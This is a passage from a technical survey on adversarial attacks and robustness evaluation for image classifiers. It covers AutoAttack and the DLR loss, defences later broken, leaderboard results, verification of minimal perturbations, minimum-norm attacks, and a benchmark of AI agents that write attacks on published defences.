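Adversarial training with PGD has held up well, but many of the defences that competed with it have not. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. Researchers no longer consider breaking one defence much of a contribution, so attack papers tend to break several at once. According to the same paper, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke eight in 2018, and Florian Tramèr's team broke thirteen in 2020.

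According to Carlini and colleagues, false claims of robustness most often come from gradient masking, along with the closely related problem of obfuscated gradients. A defence may filter the image with an operation that has no useful derivative, or randomise its output, so that an attacker who follows the gradient goes the wrong way. This was well known by 2020, and many teams had designed attacks specifically for their own defence, but Tramèr's team found that these attacks were often too weak.

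Anyone who tests a defence with PGD has to choose a loss, a step size, a number of steps and a number of restarts, and a poor choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein wanted a test without such choices, so their AutoAttack, published in 2020, runs four attacks with the same settings on every network. They recommended it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

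### Two faults in PGD

PGD takes steps of a fixed size. Large steps keep overshooting the best points, and very small ones don't get far. Croce and Hein found that the loss usually levels off after a few iterations, so a thousand steps may be hardly better than fifty. The number of steps in a published evaluation is therefore a poor guide to the attack's strength.

Running an attack for too few steps can also make a network look more robust than it is. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one CIFAR-10 network with increasingly strong weight decay and another without any regularisation. Against five steps of PGD, the first network classified 7.11% of images correctly and the second only 0.12%. With 100 steps, the first network's accuracy fell below 0.1% as well, which showed that weight decay had only slowed the attack down.

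The other fault is the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient vanishes when the logits are large, as it did with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network from 2019 by dividing its logits by 10, 100 and 1,000, which does not change its decisions. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective, but it worked much better on the rescaled logits.

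### A margin without a unit

The margin loss avoids softmax, but its value still grows with the logits. Croce and Hein divide it by another difference of logits. With z₍₁₎ for the largest logit and z₍₃₎ for the third largest, their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The attacker maximises the rescaled margin loss. For logits (5, 2, 0), with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 2)/(5 − 0) = −0.6. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −300/500, which is also −0.6.

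| Logits, first class correct | Margin | Cross-entropy | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 0) | 3 | 0.055 | −0.6 |
| (500, 200, 0) | 300 | 5 × 10⁻¹³¹ | −0.6 |
| (5, 4, 0) | 1 | 0.32 | −0.2 |
| (4, 5, 0) | −1 | 1.32 | 0.2 |
| (5, 2, −5) | 3 | 0.049 | −0.3 |

The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 while the classifier is right, and is positive only when it is wrong.

The last row shows a side effect of the denominator. Lowering the third logit from 0 to −5 moves the loss halfway to zero, although the margin is still 3. Croce and Hein wanted the loss to favour points where the correct class and its closest rival are nearly equal and the third class is well behind. But an attacker far from the boundary may then spend effort on a class that has no bearing on the label. At logits (5, 2, 0), differentiating the loss gives

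0.20 · ∇z₂ − 0.08 · ∇z₁ − 0.12 · ∇z₃

so the attack gives more weight to lowering the third class than to lowering the correct one. The plain margin loss gives equal weight to the first two logits and ignores the third. As the margin approaches zero, the weight on the third logit disappears and the two losses point in the same direction.

It's also unclear how much the attacker gains from a scale-invariant loss. Multiplying the margin loss by 100 doesn't change the path of an L∞ attack that uses sign steps, because each step depends only on the sign of each gradient entry. Croce and Hein say only that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask the margin loss's gradient too.

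A targeted version replaces the largest wrong logit with z_t, the logit of the target class t. If t ranks third, the numerator and denominator are equal and the loss is constant at −1, so its gradient is zero. The targeted loss therefore uses the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits in the denominator. For logits (5, 2, 0, −2) and the third class as target, the loss is −5/(5 + 1), or about −0.83, and its gradient is nonzero.

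### A step size that adjusts itself

Croce and Hein's version of PGD, called Auto-PGD or APGD, requires only the number of steps. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can move a pixel from one edge of its permitted range to the other, and reduces them when progress slows. With 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check it halves the step size if

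- fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or
- the best loss has not improved since the last check, and the step size did not change then either.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best point so far and continues from there. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one as momentum. The large early steps explore the permitted set, and the small later ones search around the best point. If APGD halves the step size at every check, the final step size is ε/128.

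Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with the DLR loss. It did worse mostly on networks with masked gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

The average effect of the new step rule was small. These are the average robust accuracies over the 43 networks, so lower figures mean a stronger attack:

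| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered accuracy by four to five points, while changing the step rule lowered it by one or two.

### Four attacks on every image

AutoAttack combines two APGD attacks with two older ones of a different kind:

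1. APGD maximises the cross-entropy in a single run.
2. APGD maximises the targeted DLR loss, once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, Croce and Hein's own minimum-norm attack, looks for the nearest boundary with each of the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, makes up to 5,000 queries.

Each run of the first three attacks takes 100 iterations. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so a defence has to resist several methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. The results for four CIFAR-10 defences show why that helps:

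| Defence | No attack | Reported by its designers | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
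| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The cross-entropy attack found almost no adversarial examples for the neural level sets network, the one with the oversized logits. FAB found none for k-winners-take-all, a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer. The targeted DLR attack was within 12 points of the best single attack on every network, whereas cross-entropy was behind by as much as 89 points, Square Attack by 70 and FAB by 59.

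Croce and Hein tested 49 networks without random components. AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 points in eight. The worst case was an MNIST defence that fell from 64.25% to zero. Some of the published figures came from only part of the test set, which may explain a few of the small differences. In the one exception, AutoAttack's result was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which the defence's designers had obtained with 180 restarts of a PGD variant.

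Randomised defences need extra care because the gradient changes from one computation to the next. In nine tests on such defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients for each step. Accuracy fell below the published figure in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

### Does a margin loss beat cross-entropy?

Croce and Hein report results for APGD with cross-entropy and with the untargeted DLR loss on 24 CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255. Accuracy was lower with the DLR loss on 16 networks and with cross-entropy on the other eight. The DLR loss reduced accuracy by 8.4 points more on average, but the median difference is only 0.9 points because seven networks account for nearly all of the total. On one of these seven, accuracy was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.49% with the DLR loss.

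Except against randomised defences, cross-entropy never beat the DLR loss by more than two points. On Mądry and colleagues' network it reduced accuracy to 44.75%, against 46.03% for the DLR loss, even though the DLR attack had five random starts and the cross-entropy attack only one. Cross-entropy was also better in all nine tests of randomised defences, by 0.6 to 5.4 points. A tester who could use only one loss would therefore risk much more by choosing cross-entropy, but would sometimes get a slightly better result.

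Results for the plain margin loss are similar. Gao and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 comparison appears in the previous section, also attacked adversarially trained networks on three other datasets. With 20 steps of PGD, the margin loss succeeded on more images than cross-entropy, by 1.0 percentage point on CIFAR-100, 2.4 on Tiny-ImageNet and 3.2 on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Attacking each wrong class separately added another 1.8 to 2.5 points but required more runs.

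Choosing the target class can matter far more on other networks. Against a 2019 defence called sensible adversarial learning, the untargeted DLR attack left accuracy at 48.41%, and the targeted one reduced it to 35.93%. The targeted attack was stronger on 35 of the 36 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks in Croce and Hein's comparison. On MNIST the untargeted attack usually did better, but Square Attack beat both.

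It is also unclear whether rescaling the margin helps. Croce and Hein found that the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss on individual networks and never more than 5 points better. Gao and colleagues compared seven ways of scaling the logits on one CIFAR-10 network, attacking each wrong class separately, and had the most success with no scaling. The weights on the other logits in the DLR gradient may be part of the reason. The experiments are compatible, since there is little reason to rescale the logits of an adversarially trained network when they are already moderate. The seven versions also succeeded on partly different images, so an attacker with enough computing time can gain from trying more than one.

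Even the plain margin loss, though a sound objective, can have gradients that guide an attack poorly. If one of its two logits has a much larger gradient than the other, the attack mostly follows that logit and may stall where it levels off, even though changing the other logit would have led to an adversarial example. Researchers call this problem imbalanced gradients.

Running several losses against several classes takes time. Gao and colleagues found that AutoAttack took about 100 times as long as 20 steps of PGD when it attacked the wrong classes separately. Their minimum-margin attack combines the unscaled margin with APGD-style step sizes. It tries a few of the highest-scoring wrong classes in turn and stops as soon as one attack succeeds. On a small CIFAR-10 network, it gave results comparable to AutoAttack's in about 2% of the time, which makes it more practical for checking a network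 during training.

### The best networks in 2026

AutoAttack remains the usual robustness test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still described it as the standard tool behind the RobustBench leaderboard. The leaderboard also lists a "best known" accuracy for each network, in case another attack has beaten AutoAttack, and marks AutoAttack results that may be unreliable.

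In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at ε = 8/255 and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with 300 million synthetic images for *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Mądry and colleagues' network had a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same list. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench was 42.66%.

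Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report a higher CIFAR-10 result of 74.97%. They ran AutoAttack on their network themselves, and the network did not appear on the April leaderboard. Vision transformers split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to each other, whereas most leading CIFAR-10 networks are convolutional.

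On ImageNet the usual budget is half as large, at ε = 4/255. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) gives robust accuracies from 26% to 64% at this budget for the networks it tests. In 2020, the one ImageNet network that Croce and Hein tested at the same budget reached 27.6%. The top of the 2026 range may be too low, because the CIFAR-10 range in *VanillaBench* also stops at 64%, almost ten points below the best network on RobustBench.

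For ordinary adversarially trained networks, AutoAttack seems to do nearly as well as stronger attacks. The designers of eleven CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench tested them with a combination of AutoAttack and Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack. The networks' accuracies under the combined attack were at most 0.13 points lower than under AutoAttack alone.

AutoAttack is less reliable when someone adds an unusual component to a trained network. MeanSparse, from 2024, suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their mean. Another defence, from 2021, adds a block that processes the features with a differential equation. Both seemed to improve the networks to which their designers added them, until other attacks lowered the results:

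| Added component | Dataset | Original network | With the component, AutoAttack | With the component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each modified network ended up with lower robust accuracy than the original. The better attack on MeanSparse was still APGD, but it computed the gradient with a smooth approximation in place of the added component. Adversarial examples made for the original network were enough against the differential-equation block. Square Attack with 30 restarts also reduced the robust accuracy of k-winners-take-all further, from 18.50% to 7.40%.

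### Paying for robustness with data and computing time

Most of the improvement since 2017 has come from refinements of adversarial training, more training images and larger networks. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so recent teams generate millions more with diffusion models, which learn to produce new images resembling the training data. Wu and colleagues measured how much this helps a vision transformer. Trained on the original images alone, it classified 56.85% of images correctly under 40 steps of PGD. Accuracy rose to 73.56% with generated images alone and to 73.77% with a mixture that was 90% generated.

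Longer training and larger models helped less. Wu and colleagues' smaller transformer reached 71.31% accuracy under AutoAttack after 2,000 passes through the training data and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger one reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000. By their reported training speeds, the larger model's 10,000 passes took about 16 times as long as the smaller model's 2,000, and accuracy was 3.7 points higher.

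The returns depend on how a team divides its computing budget. Bartoldson and colleagues derived the first scaling laws for adversarial training, formulas that relate robustness to the size of the network, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. They found that earlier leading methods had used more computation than their robustness required. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* also derives scaling laws, to estimate how long extra computing power can keep improving results. It notes that the best networks are often very large and come from industrial laboratories with large budgets, which leaves smaller groups few ways to compete on the leaderboard.

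### AI agents that test defences

Fixed attacks such as AutoAttack fail against defences that need a custom attack, and designing one takes an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code, can do this work. Carlini and colleagues started from 612,495 papers and narrowed them to 211 that describe sufficiently different defences and have public code. After a few hours' effort on each, they could get only 46 to run. The rest failed mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions.

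The benchmark has 51 implementations from those 46 papers and 24 from a self-study course that reimplements published defences in clean, simple code. The agent receives the defence's code, a working way to run it and 1,000 images. It must return altered images within the usual L∞ budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. An attack succeeds if the defence's accuracy drops below half of its accuracy on unaltered images.

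This criterion is easy to check but coarse. For a network with 90% clean accuracy, an agent that reduces accuracy to 44% succeeds even if the designers claimed only 45%. Carlini and colleagues also warn that they may have run some defences with poor settings, so success on the benchmark does not prove that the original defence is broken.

In the first version, from March 2025, the agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research implementations and 13 of the 24 course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at the exercises, where it broke 18, but managed only six of the research implementations. (One of the paper's figures puts this last number at nine.)

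Carlini and colleagues divided the task into stages, which shows where the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A single sign step worked on 13 of these, and a full iterative attack on 11. So most failures occurred before the agent had a usable gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the software library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

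In some cases the agent obtained a useless gradient. For one defence, it replaced an operation that had no derivative with a made-up gradient that added up the input pixels. Access to the paper describing the defence did not help, and giving the agent a published attack on the same defence made no significant difference. That reduces the worry that the agents were recalling known attacks from their training data.

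Later agents did better. The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations and 79% of the exercises. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Those models are now more than a year old, so current agents may well break a larger share.

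## How close attacks come to the smallest possible perturbation

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. A lower bound requires a proof that every perturbation below some size leaves the label unchanged. If an attack succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.05 and a proof rules out any smaller than 0.04, the smallest adversarial perturbation has a size between 0.04 and 0.05.

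### What a proof has to show

Verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, work with the same margin that attackers try to lower. The label stays the same throughout the permitted ball if

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of m(x + δ) > 0

A verifier calculates a number that cannot exceed the lowest margin, and certifies the label if that number is positive.

The simplest certificate uses a Lipschitz constant. Suppose a perturbation δ can change the vector of logits by at most L‖δ‖₂ in length. Let a be the change in the correct class's logit and b the change in some wrong class's logit. Then a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂², and since |a − b| is never more than √2 · √(a² + b²), the lead over that wrong class shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. The lead was at least m to begin with, so the label cannot change as long as

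‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2 · L)

In the linear example with weights (3, −4) and a margin of 2, the true distance was 0.4. If the two logits are plus and minus half the score, L is 5/√2 and the certificate is exactly 0.4. If one logit equals the score and the other is always zero, L is 5 and the certificate drops to 0.283, although the classifier makes the same decisions.

For deep networks, the bound can be far too low. With AlexNet's Lipschitz bound of roughly 790,000, an image with a margin of 10 would have a certified distance of about 0.000009. The smallest change to an image file, one brightness step in one colour value, has a length of 0.004, so the certificate would not rule out any altered file as an adversarial example.

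### Exact answers for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear across any set of inputs that activate the same units. For a fixed pattern of active units, linear programming can find the smallest L1 or L∞ perturbation that changes the label. But 50 units have about 10¹⁵ possible patterns, which is too many to check one by one.

Mixed-integer programming turns the choice of pattern into part of the problem. Let a ReLU have input a and output r, and suppose a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The solver adds a variable b that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

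r ≥ 0, r ≥ a, r ≤ u·b, r ≤ a − l·(1 − b)

These force r = a if b = 1 and r = 0 if b = 0. The solver can then discard groups of patterns when a bound shows that none of them can improve on the best solution so far. When ε is small, many units cannot switch, so they need no b.

Reluplex, a 2017 algorithm, extends the simplex method of linear programming to systems that contain ReLUs. Given a distance, it either proves that no adversarial example lies within it or returns one. A binary search over the distance then finds the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation to any chosen precision.

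Neither method escapes the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause is a well-known NP-complete problem. Now build a network with one input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

- For each clause, it computes min(1, s), where s adds up the clause's terms and "not C" counts as 1 − C. A ReLU can do this, because min(1, s) = 1 − ReLU(1 − s).
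- For each variable, it computes |2A − 1|, which reaches 1 only if A is exactly 0 or 1. Two ReLUs can do this.

With k clauses and n variables, the sum of all these values reaches k + n only if the inputs are a satisfying assignment. The network uses this sum as the logit of one class and the constant k + n as the logit of the other. When every input is 0.5, the second class has the larger logit. If a tie counts as a change of label, an adversarial example within L∞ distance ε = 0.5 of that input exists exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve all such formulas quickly.

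Real networks may be less awkward than this one, but in 2017 exact methods could still handle only a few hundred units. According to Xu and colleagues, later work, including a mixed-integer method by Vincent Tjeng's team, made the search more efficient. Designers can also train a network so that proofs about it are easier, as with the MNIST network that Croce and Hein cite.

### Attack distances against proven minima

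In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to check how far Carlini and Wagner's attack was from the true minimum perturbation. They trained a small MNIST network, which had 24 hidden units per layer, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy, and trained a second copy adversarially with PGD. They attacked ten test images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels in turn, which gave 90 cases per network and norm.

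In each case, the attack's distance served as the upper end of the search and zero as the lower end. Reluplex narrowed this range until it was below 0.001 or time ran out. To measure L1 distances, they wrote each absolute value as |x| = ReLU(2x) − x, which added one ReLU for each of the 784 pixels and slowed the search. These are the cases that Reluplex finished:

| Network and norm | Finished | Attack distance | Proven minimum | Average gap |
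|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(The last column appears to average the gaps of individual cases, so it does not follow from the two distances.)

If we exclude the row with six cases, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average. This gap is small, but it can still change a robustness figure. An image with the average distances in the third row would pass a test at ε = 0.2, even though an adversarial example exists at distance 0.193.

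Individual gaps were larger, often 30% or 40%. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, they ranged from 21% to 47%, depending on the target. In the worst cases, the first gradient steps led away from the provably nearest adversarial example and into a worse local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues started the attack slightly in the direction of the nearest example, gradient descent reached it. Starting from random points nearby hardly helped. Carlini and colleagues interpret the small average gap as support for Mądry's conjecture that gradient attacks are about as good as any. The large gaps show a weakness in the conjecture, because to close them the attacker would need to know the right direction beforehand.

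The finished cases are also a biased sample. On the ordinary network, the L∞ attack distance averaged 0.042 over the finished cases but 0.063 over all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish when the boundary was near. Yet it finished more often on the adversarially trained network, even though distances were longer there. Carlini and colleagues suspected this was because fewer of that network's ReLUs switched on or off between an image and its adversarial example, but they found no significant difference between the networks.

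The proofs give stronger evidence about the defence than an attack could, because no future attack can find a perturbation smaller than the proven minimum for an image. In the 35 L∞ cases that Reluplex finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165. In seven of the 35, however, the minimum distance shrank, by 12.8% on average. It is unknown how far either result carries over to a network thousands of times larger.

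### Searching without a penalty weight

For larger networks, researchers can only compare attacks with each other. Much of the work since 2016 has tried to match Carlini and Wagner's distances without their slow search for the penalty weight c. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Rony, Hafemann and colleagues found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000.

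Their attack, DDN, has no penalty. It keeps a current length ε and adjusts it after every step. It starts with δ = 0 and ε = 1, and then repeats the following:

1. Compute the gradient g of the cross-entropy at x + δ, and set u = δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂.
2. If the network mislabels x + δ, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Set δ = ε · u / ‖u‖₂, and clip x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.

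The attack returns the shortest perturbation that changed the label. Rony and colleagues set γ to 0.05 and reduced the step size α from 1 to 0.01. They also rounded each image to 256 brightness levels at every step.

In the linear example, without the box constraint, u always points at the boundary, so only the length changes. The length jumps to 1.05 and then shrinks by 5% per step, until at step 20 it drops to 0.396 and the label changes back. From then on, the perturbed input alternates between the two sides of the boundary. One increase and one decrease together multiply the length by 1 − γ², or 0.9975, so the successful lengths fall slowly from 0.416 to 0.401 by step 51, close to the true minimum of 0.4.

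On real networks, the saving was large. The table gives the average L2 distance for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images:

| Images | Carlini and Wagner | Gradients used | DDN, 100 steps | DDN, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.396 | 54,007 | 1.456 | 1.424 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 0.150 | 0.148 |
| ImageNet | 0.469 | 21,309 | 0.383 | 0.362 |

On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack took 35 hours, while 100 steps of DDN took under ten minutes and failed on 0.4% of the images. DeepFool's median distance on ImageNet was lower than DDN's, 0.27 against 0.32, possibly because DDN had to produce rounded images. But on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, DeepFool's average distance was 4.96, compared with 1.84 for DDN.

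On that same network, keeping the best result of the three attacks for each image lowered the average to 1.69, so the true average minimum is at most 1.69. Carlini and Wagner's attack alone gave 2.08, at least 23% above that minimum. The gap on a robustly trained network of realistic size can therefore be larger than the gap measured with Reluplex.

### Other norms

DDN stretches or shrinks every perturbation to exactly the length ε. This works poorly in L0 and L1, where it hinders the search for a better direction. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, instead shorten the perturbation only if it exceeds ε. Their attack, FMN, follows the gradient of the margin instead of the cross-entropy. Until it finds a first adversarial example, it sets

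ε = ‖δ‖_p + m / ‖∇m‖_q

which is the current length plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance, with the dual norm in the denominator. After that it adjusts ε by a percentage, as DDN does, but the percentage shrinks over time so that the oscillation dies down. For L0, where ε is a number of coordinates, the attack keeps the ε largest changes and undoes the rest.

Pintor and colleagues gave each attack about 1,000 queries per image and tuned its settings. FMN performed about as well as its rivals in L2 and L∞, but the differences in L1 were much larger. Against an MNIST network trained so that its L∞ robustness could be proved, the median L1 distance was 1.96 with FMN, 5.44 with the Brendel and Bethge attack, and 109.4 with Croce and Hein's FAB. The Brendel and Bethge attack starts from a misclassified image and follows the boundary inwards. Using FAB alone would have overestimated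 the network's median L1 distance more than fiftyfold. FMN's median rose to 4.99 when every image had to share the same settings.

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, kept the penalty but let the attack adjust its weight as it goes. They minimise

D(x + δ, x) + P(h, ρ, μ)

where D is any differentiable distance and h is the margin, rescaled much as in AutoAttack's DLR loss. The penalty P grows with h. Its slope at h = 0 is the multiplier μ, which plays the part of c, and the parameter ρ controls how sharply the penalty bends there. Standard augmented Lagrangian methods solve the whole problem for one μ, replace μ with the slope of P at the solution, and start again. This attack, ALMA, updates μ after every gradient step. While the label is still correct, μ rises, and once it has changed, μ falls. In the linear example with squared distance and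 an unscaled margin, the right multiplier is 0.16, the value of c at which Carlini and Wagner's loss first reached the boundary.

Updating μ so often made it jump, and each jump lengthened the perturbation. A running average fixed this by setting the new μ to 90% of the old value plus 10% of the new slope. For one MNIST digit, this reduced the final L2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71.

The L0 norm needs a different trick, because it has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

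sum over i of δ_i² / (δ_i² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack minimises the sum of these values, divided by the number of inputs, plus the margin cut off at zero. Once the label has changed, the margin term is zero, so the attack reduces only the sum, removing changes until the label flips back. The balance between the two terms is fixed, so there is no need to search for c.

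With this approximation alone, the attack changed every input value slightly. σ-zero therefore resets to zero any change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3, rises while the network mislabels the image and falls otherwise. On one CIFAR-10 network trained for L1 robustness, σ-zero changed a median of 32 of the 3,072 colour values, against 52 for FMN and 34 for the Brendel and Bethge attack. On an undefended ImageNet network, it needed to change five or fewer values per image to cause a mislabelling in half the images. The Brendel and Bethge attack came close to these results, but on ImageNet it took about three minutes or more per image, while σ-zero took one to six seconds.

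### Ranking the attacks

Each of these papers used its own networks and settings and chose which attacks to compare against. *AttackBench* tested 20 attacks under the same conditions on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet networks. It used 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and the designers' own code. Each attack was allowed 2,000 queries per image. Forward and backward passes each counted as one query, so an ordinary gradient attack could take 1,000 steps. Fixed-budget attacks had to divide their queries among ten values of ε to find the smallest one that worked.

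The benchmark's score, called optimality, compares curves of robust accuracy. Let A be the area under an attack's curve from zero to ε₀, and A* the area for an imaginary best attack that takes the shortest perturbation any implementation found for each image. The value ε₀ is the point where the best attack's curve reaches zero. With ρ for accuracy on unaltered images, the score is

(ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

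The area under such a curve is the average distance, with anything above ε₀ counted as ε₀. For the five images from the first section, with minimal distances of 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4, ρ is 0.8, ε₀ is 1.4 and A* is 0.62. An attack whose distances are all 10% too long has an area of 0.654 and scores 93%.

The score depends heavily on the hardest image, because that image sets ε₀. If the largest distance were 14 instead of 1.4, the same 10% error would score 99.6%. High scores are therefore easier to reach on some networks than on others. A score of 100% would mean only that no other tested attack did better. Even a single gradient step, repeated with different budgets, reached 62.9% on CIFAR-10 in L∞.

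These attacks came first, with scores averaged over the networks:

| Norm | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | σ-zero, 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 98% |
| L2 | DDN, 92.9% (level with APGD) | DDN, above 98% |
| L∞ | targeted APGD, 97.6% | targeted APGD, 99.2% |

(PDPGD is another minimum-norm attack, which updates the perturbation and a penalty weight together.)

Croce and Hein designed APGD for a fixed perturbation budget, but with a simple search over ε it matched or beat most attacks built for the minimum-norm problem. FMN scored 90.8% in L2 and 85.3% in L0 on CIFAR-10, and ALMA scored 92.5% in L1 on ImageNet. Almost all the leading attacks normalise the gradient, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. Some of the benchmark's designers also helped to create σ-zero, DDN, FMN and ALMA, so the ranking is not fully independent, though the benchmark's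 code is public and others can add attacks.

Two implementations of the same attack could differ more than two different attacks. In L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the library ART scored about 26%. ART's version used five random starts instead of one, which exhausted the queries before it could try smaller perturbation budgets. On ImageNet, the original scored 36.2% in L2 and 39.1% in L∞, while the version in the library AdvLib scored 95.9% and 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's version used the DLR loss. This difference may not fully explain the gap, since the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

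One version of DeepFool crashed on certain labels, and the original Brendel and Bethge code crashed unless every image in a batch started out misclassified. Many implementations return the last perturbation they tried, even if an earlier one was smaller. *AttackBench* corrects for this by recording the best perturbation during the run, so a researcher who uses the same code directly may get larger perturbations than those used for the ranking.

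## Does a small norm mean that people cannot see the change?

Most of the attacks in the previous sections use a norm to decide whether a change is small. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. The norm can be large when people see no difference, and it can be small when they see a different object.

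### A large norm that nobody notices

Suppose a 28-by-28 image shows the digit 1 as a white stroke on black, 3 pixels wide and 20 high. If the stroke moves one pixel to the right, the 20 pixels along its left edge turn black and the 20 just beyond its right edge turn white. Adding a white bar, 8 pixels long and 2 high, at the top left of the original stroke changes only 16 pixels but turns the 1 into a 7.

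| Change | What people see | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the stroke by one pixel | the same 1 | 40 | 40 | 6.32 | 1 |
| Add the bar | a 7 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1 |

Three of the norms rate the harmless change as the larger one, and L∞ rates the two as equal.

Sharif and his co-authors measured the same effect on two 32-by-32 colour photographs. Slight shifts and rotations had made a network label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The L2 norm of these changes was at least 15.83, whereas changing every colour value by the full 8/255 allowed gives an L2 norm of 1.74. Training a network to resist perturbations within the 8/255 limit gives no particular reason to expect it to resist shifts and rotations, and *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that such networks are still vulnerable to small ones.

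### What a norm limit permits

To test the other failure, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw adversarial examples meant to fool only a network, and a third saw images designed to fool people too, with perturbations of about the same size. Nobody saw two versions of the same image, so a difference in accuracy between the groups shows that the perturbations affected what people saw. The attacks targeted Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained networks.

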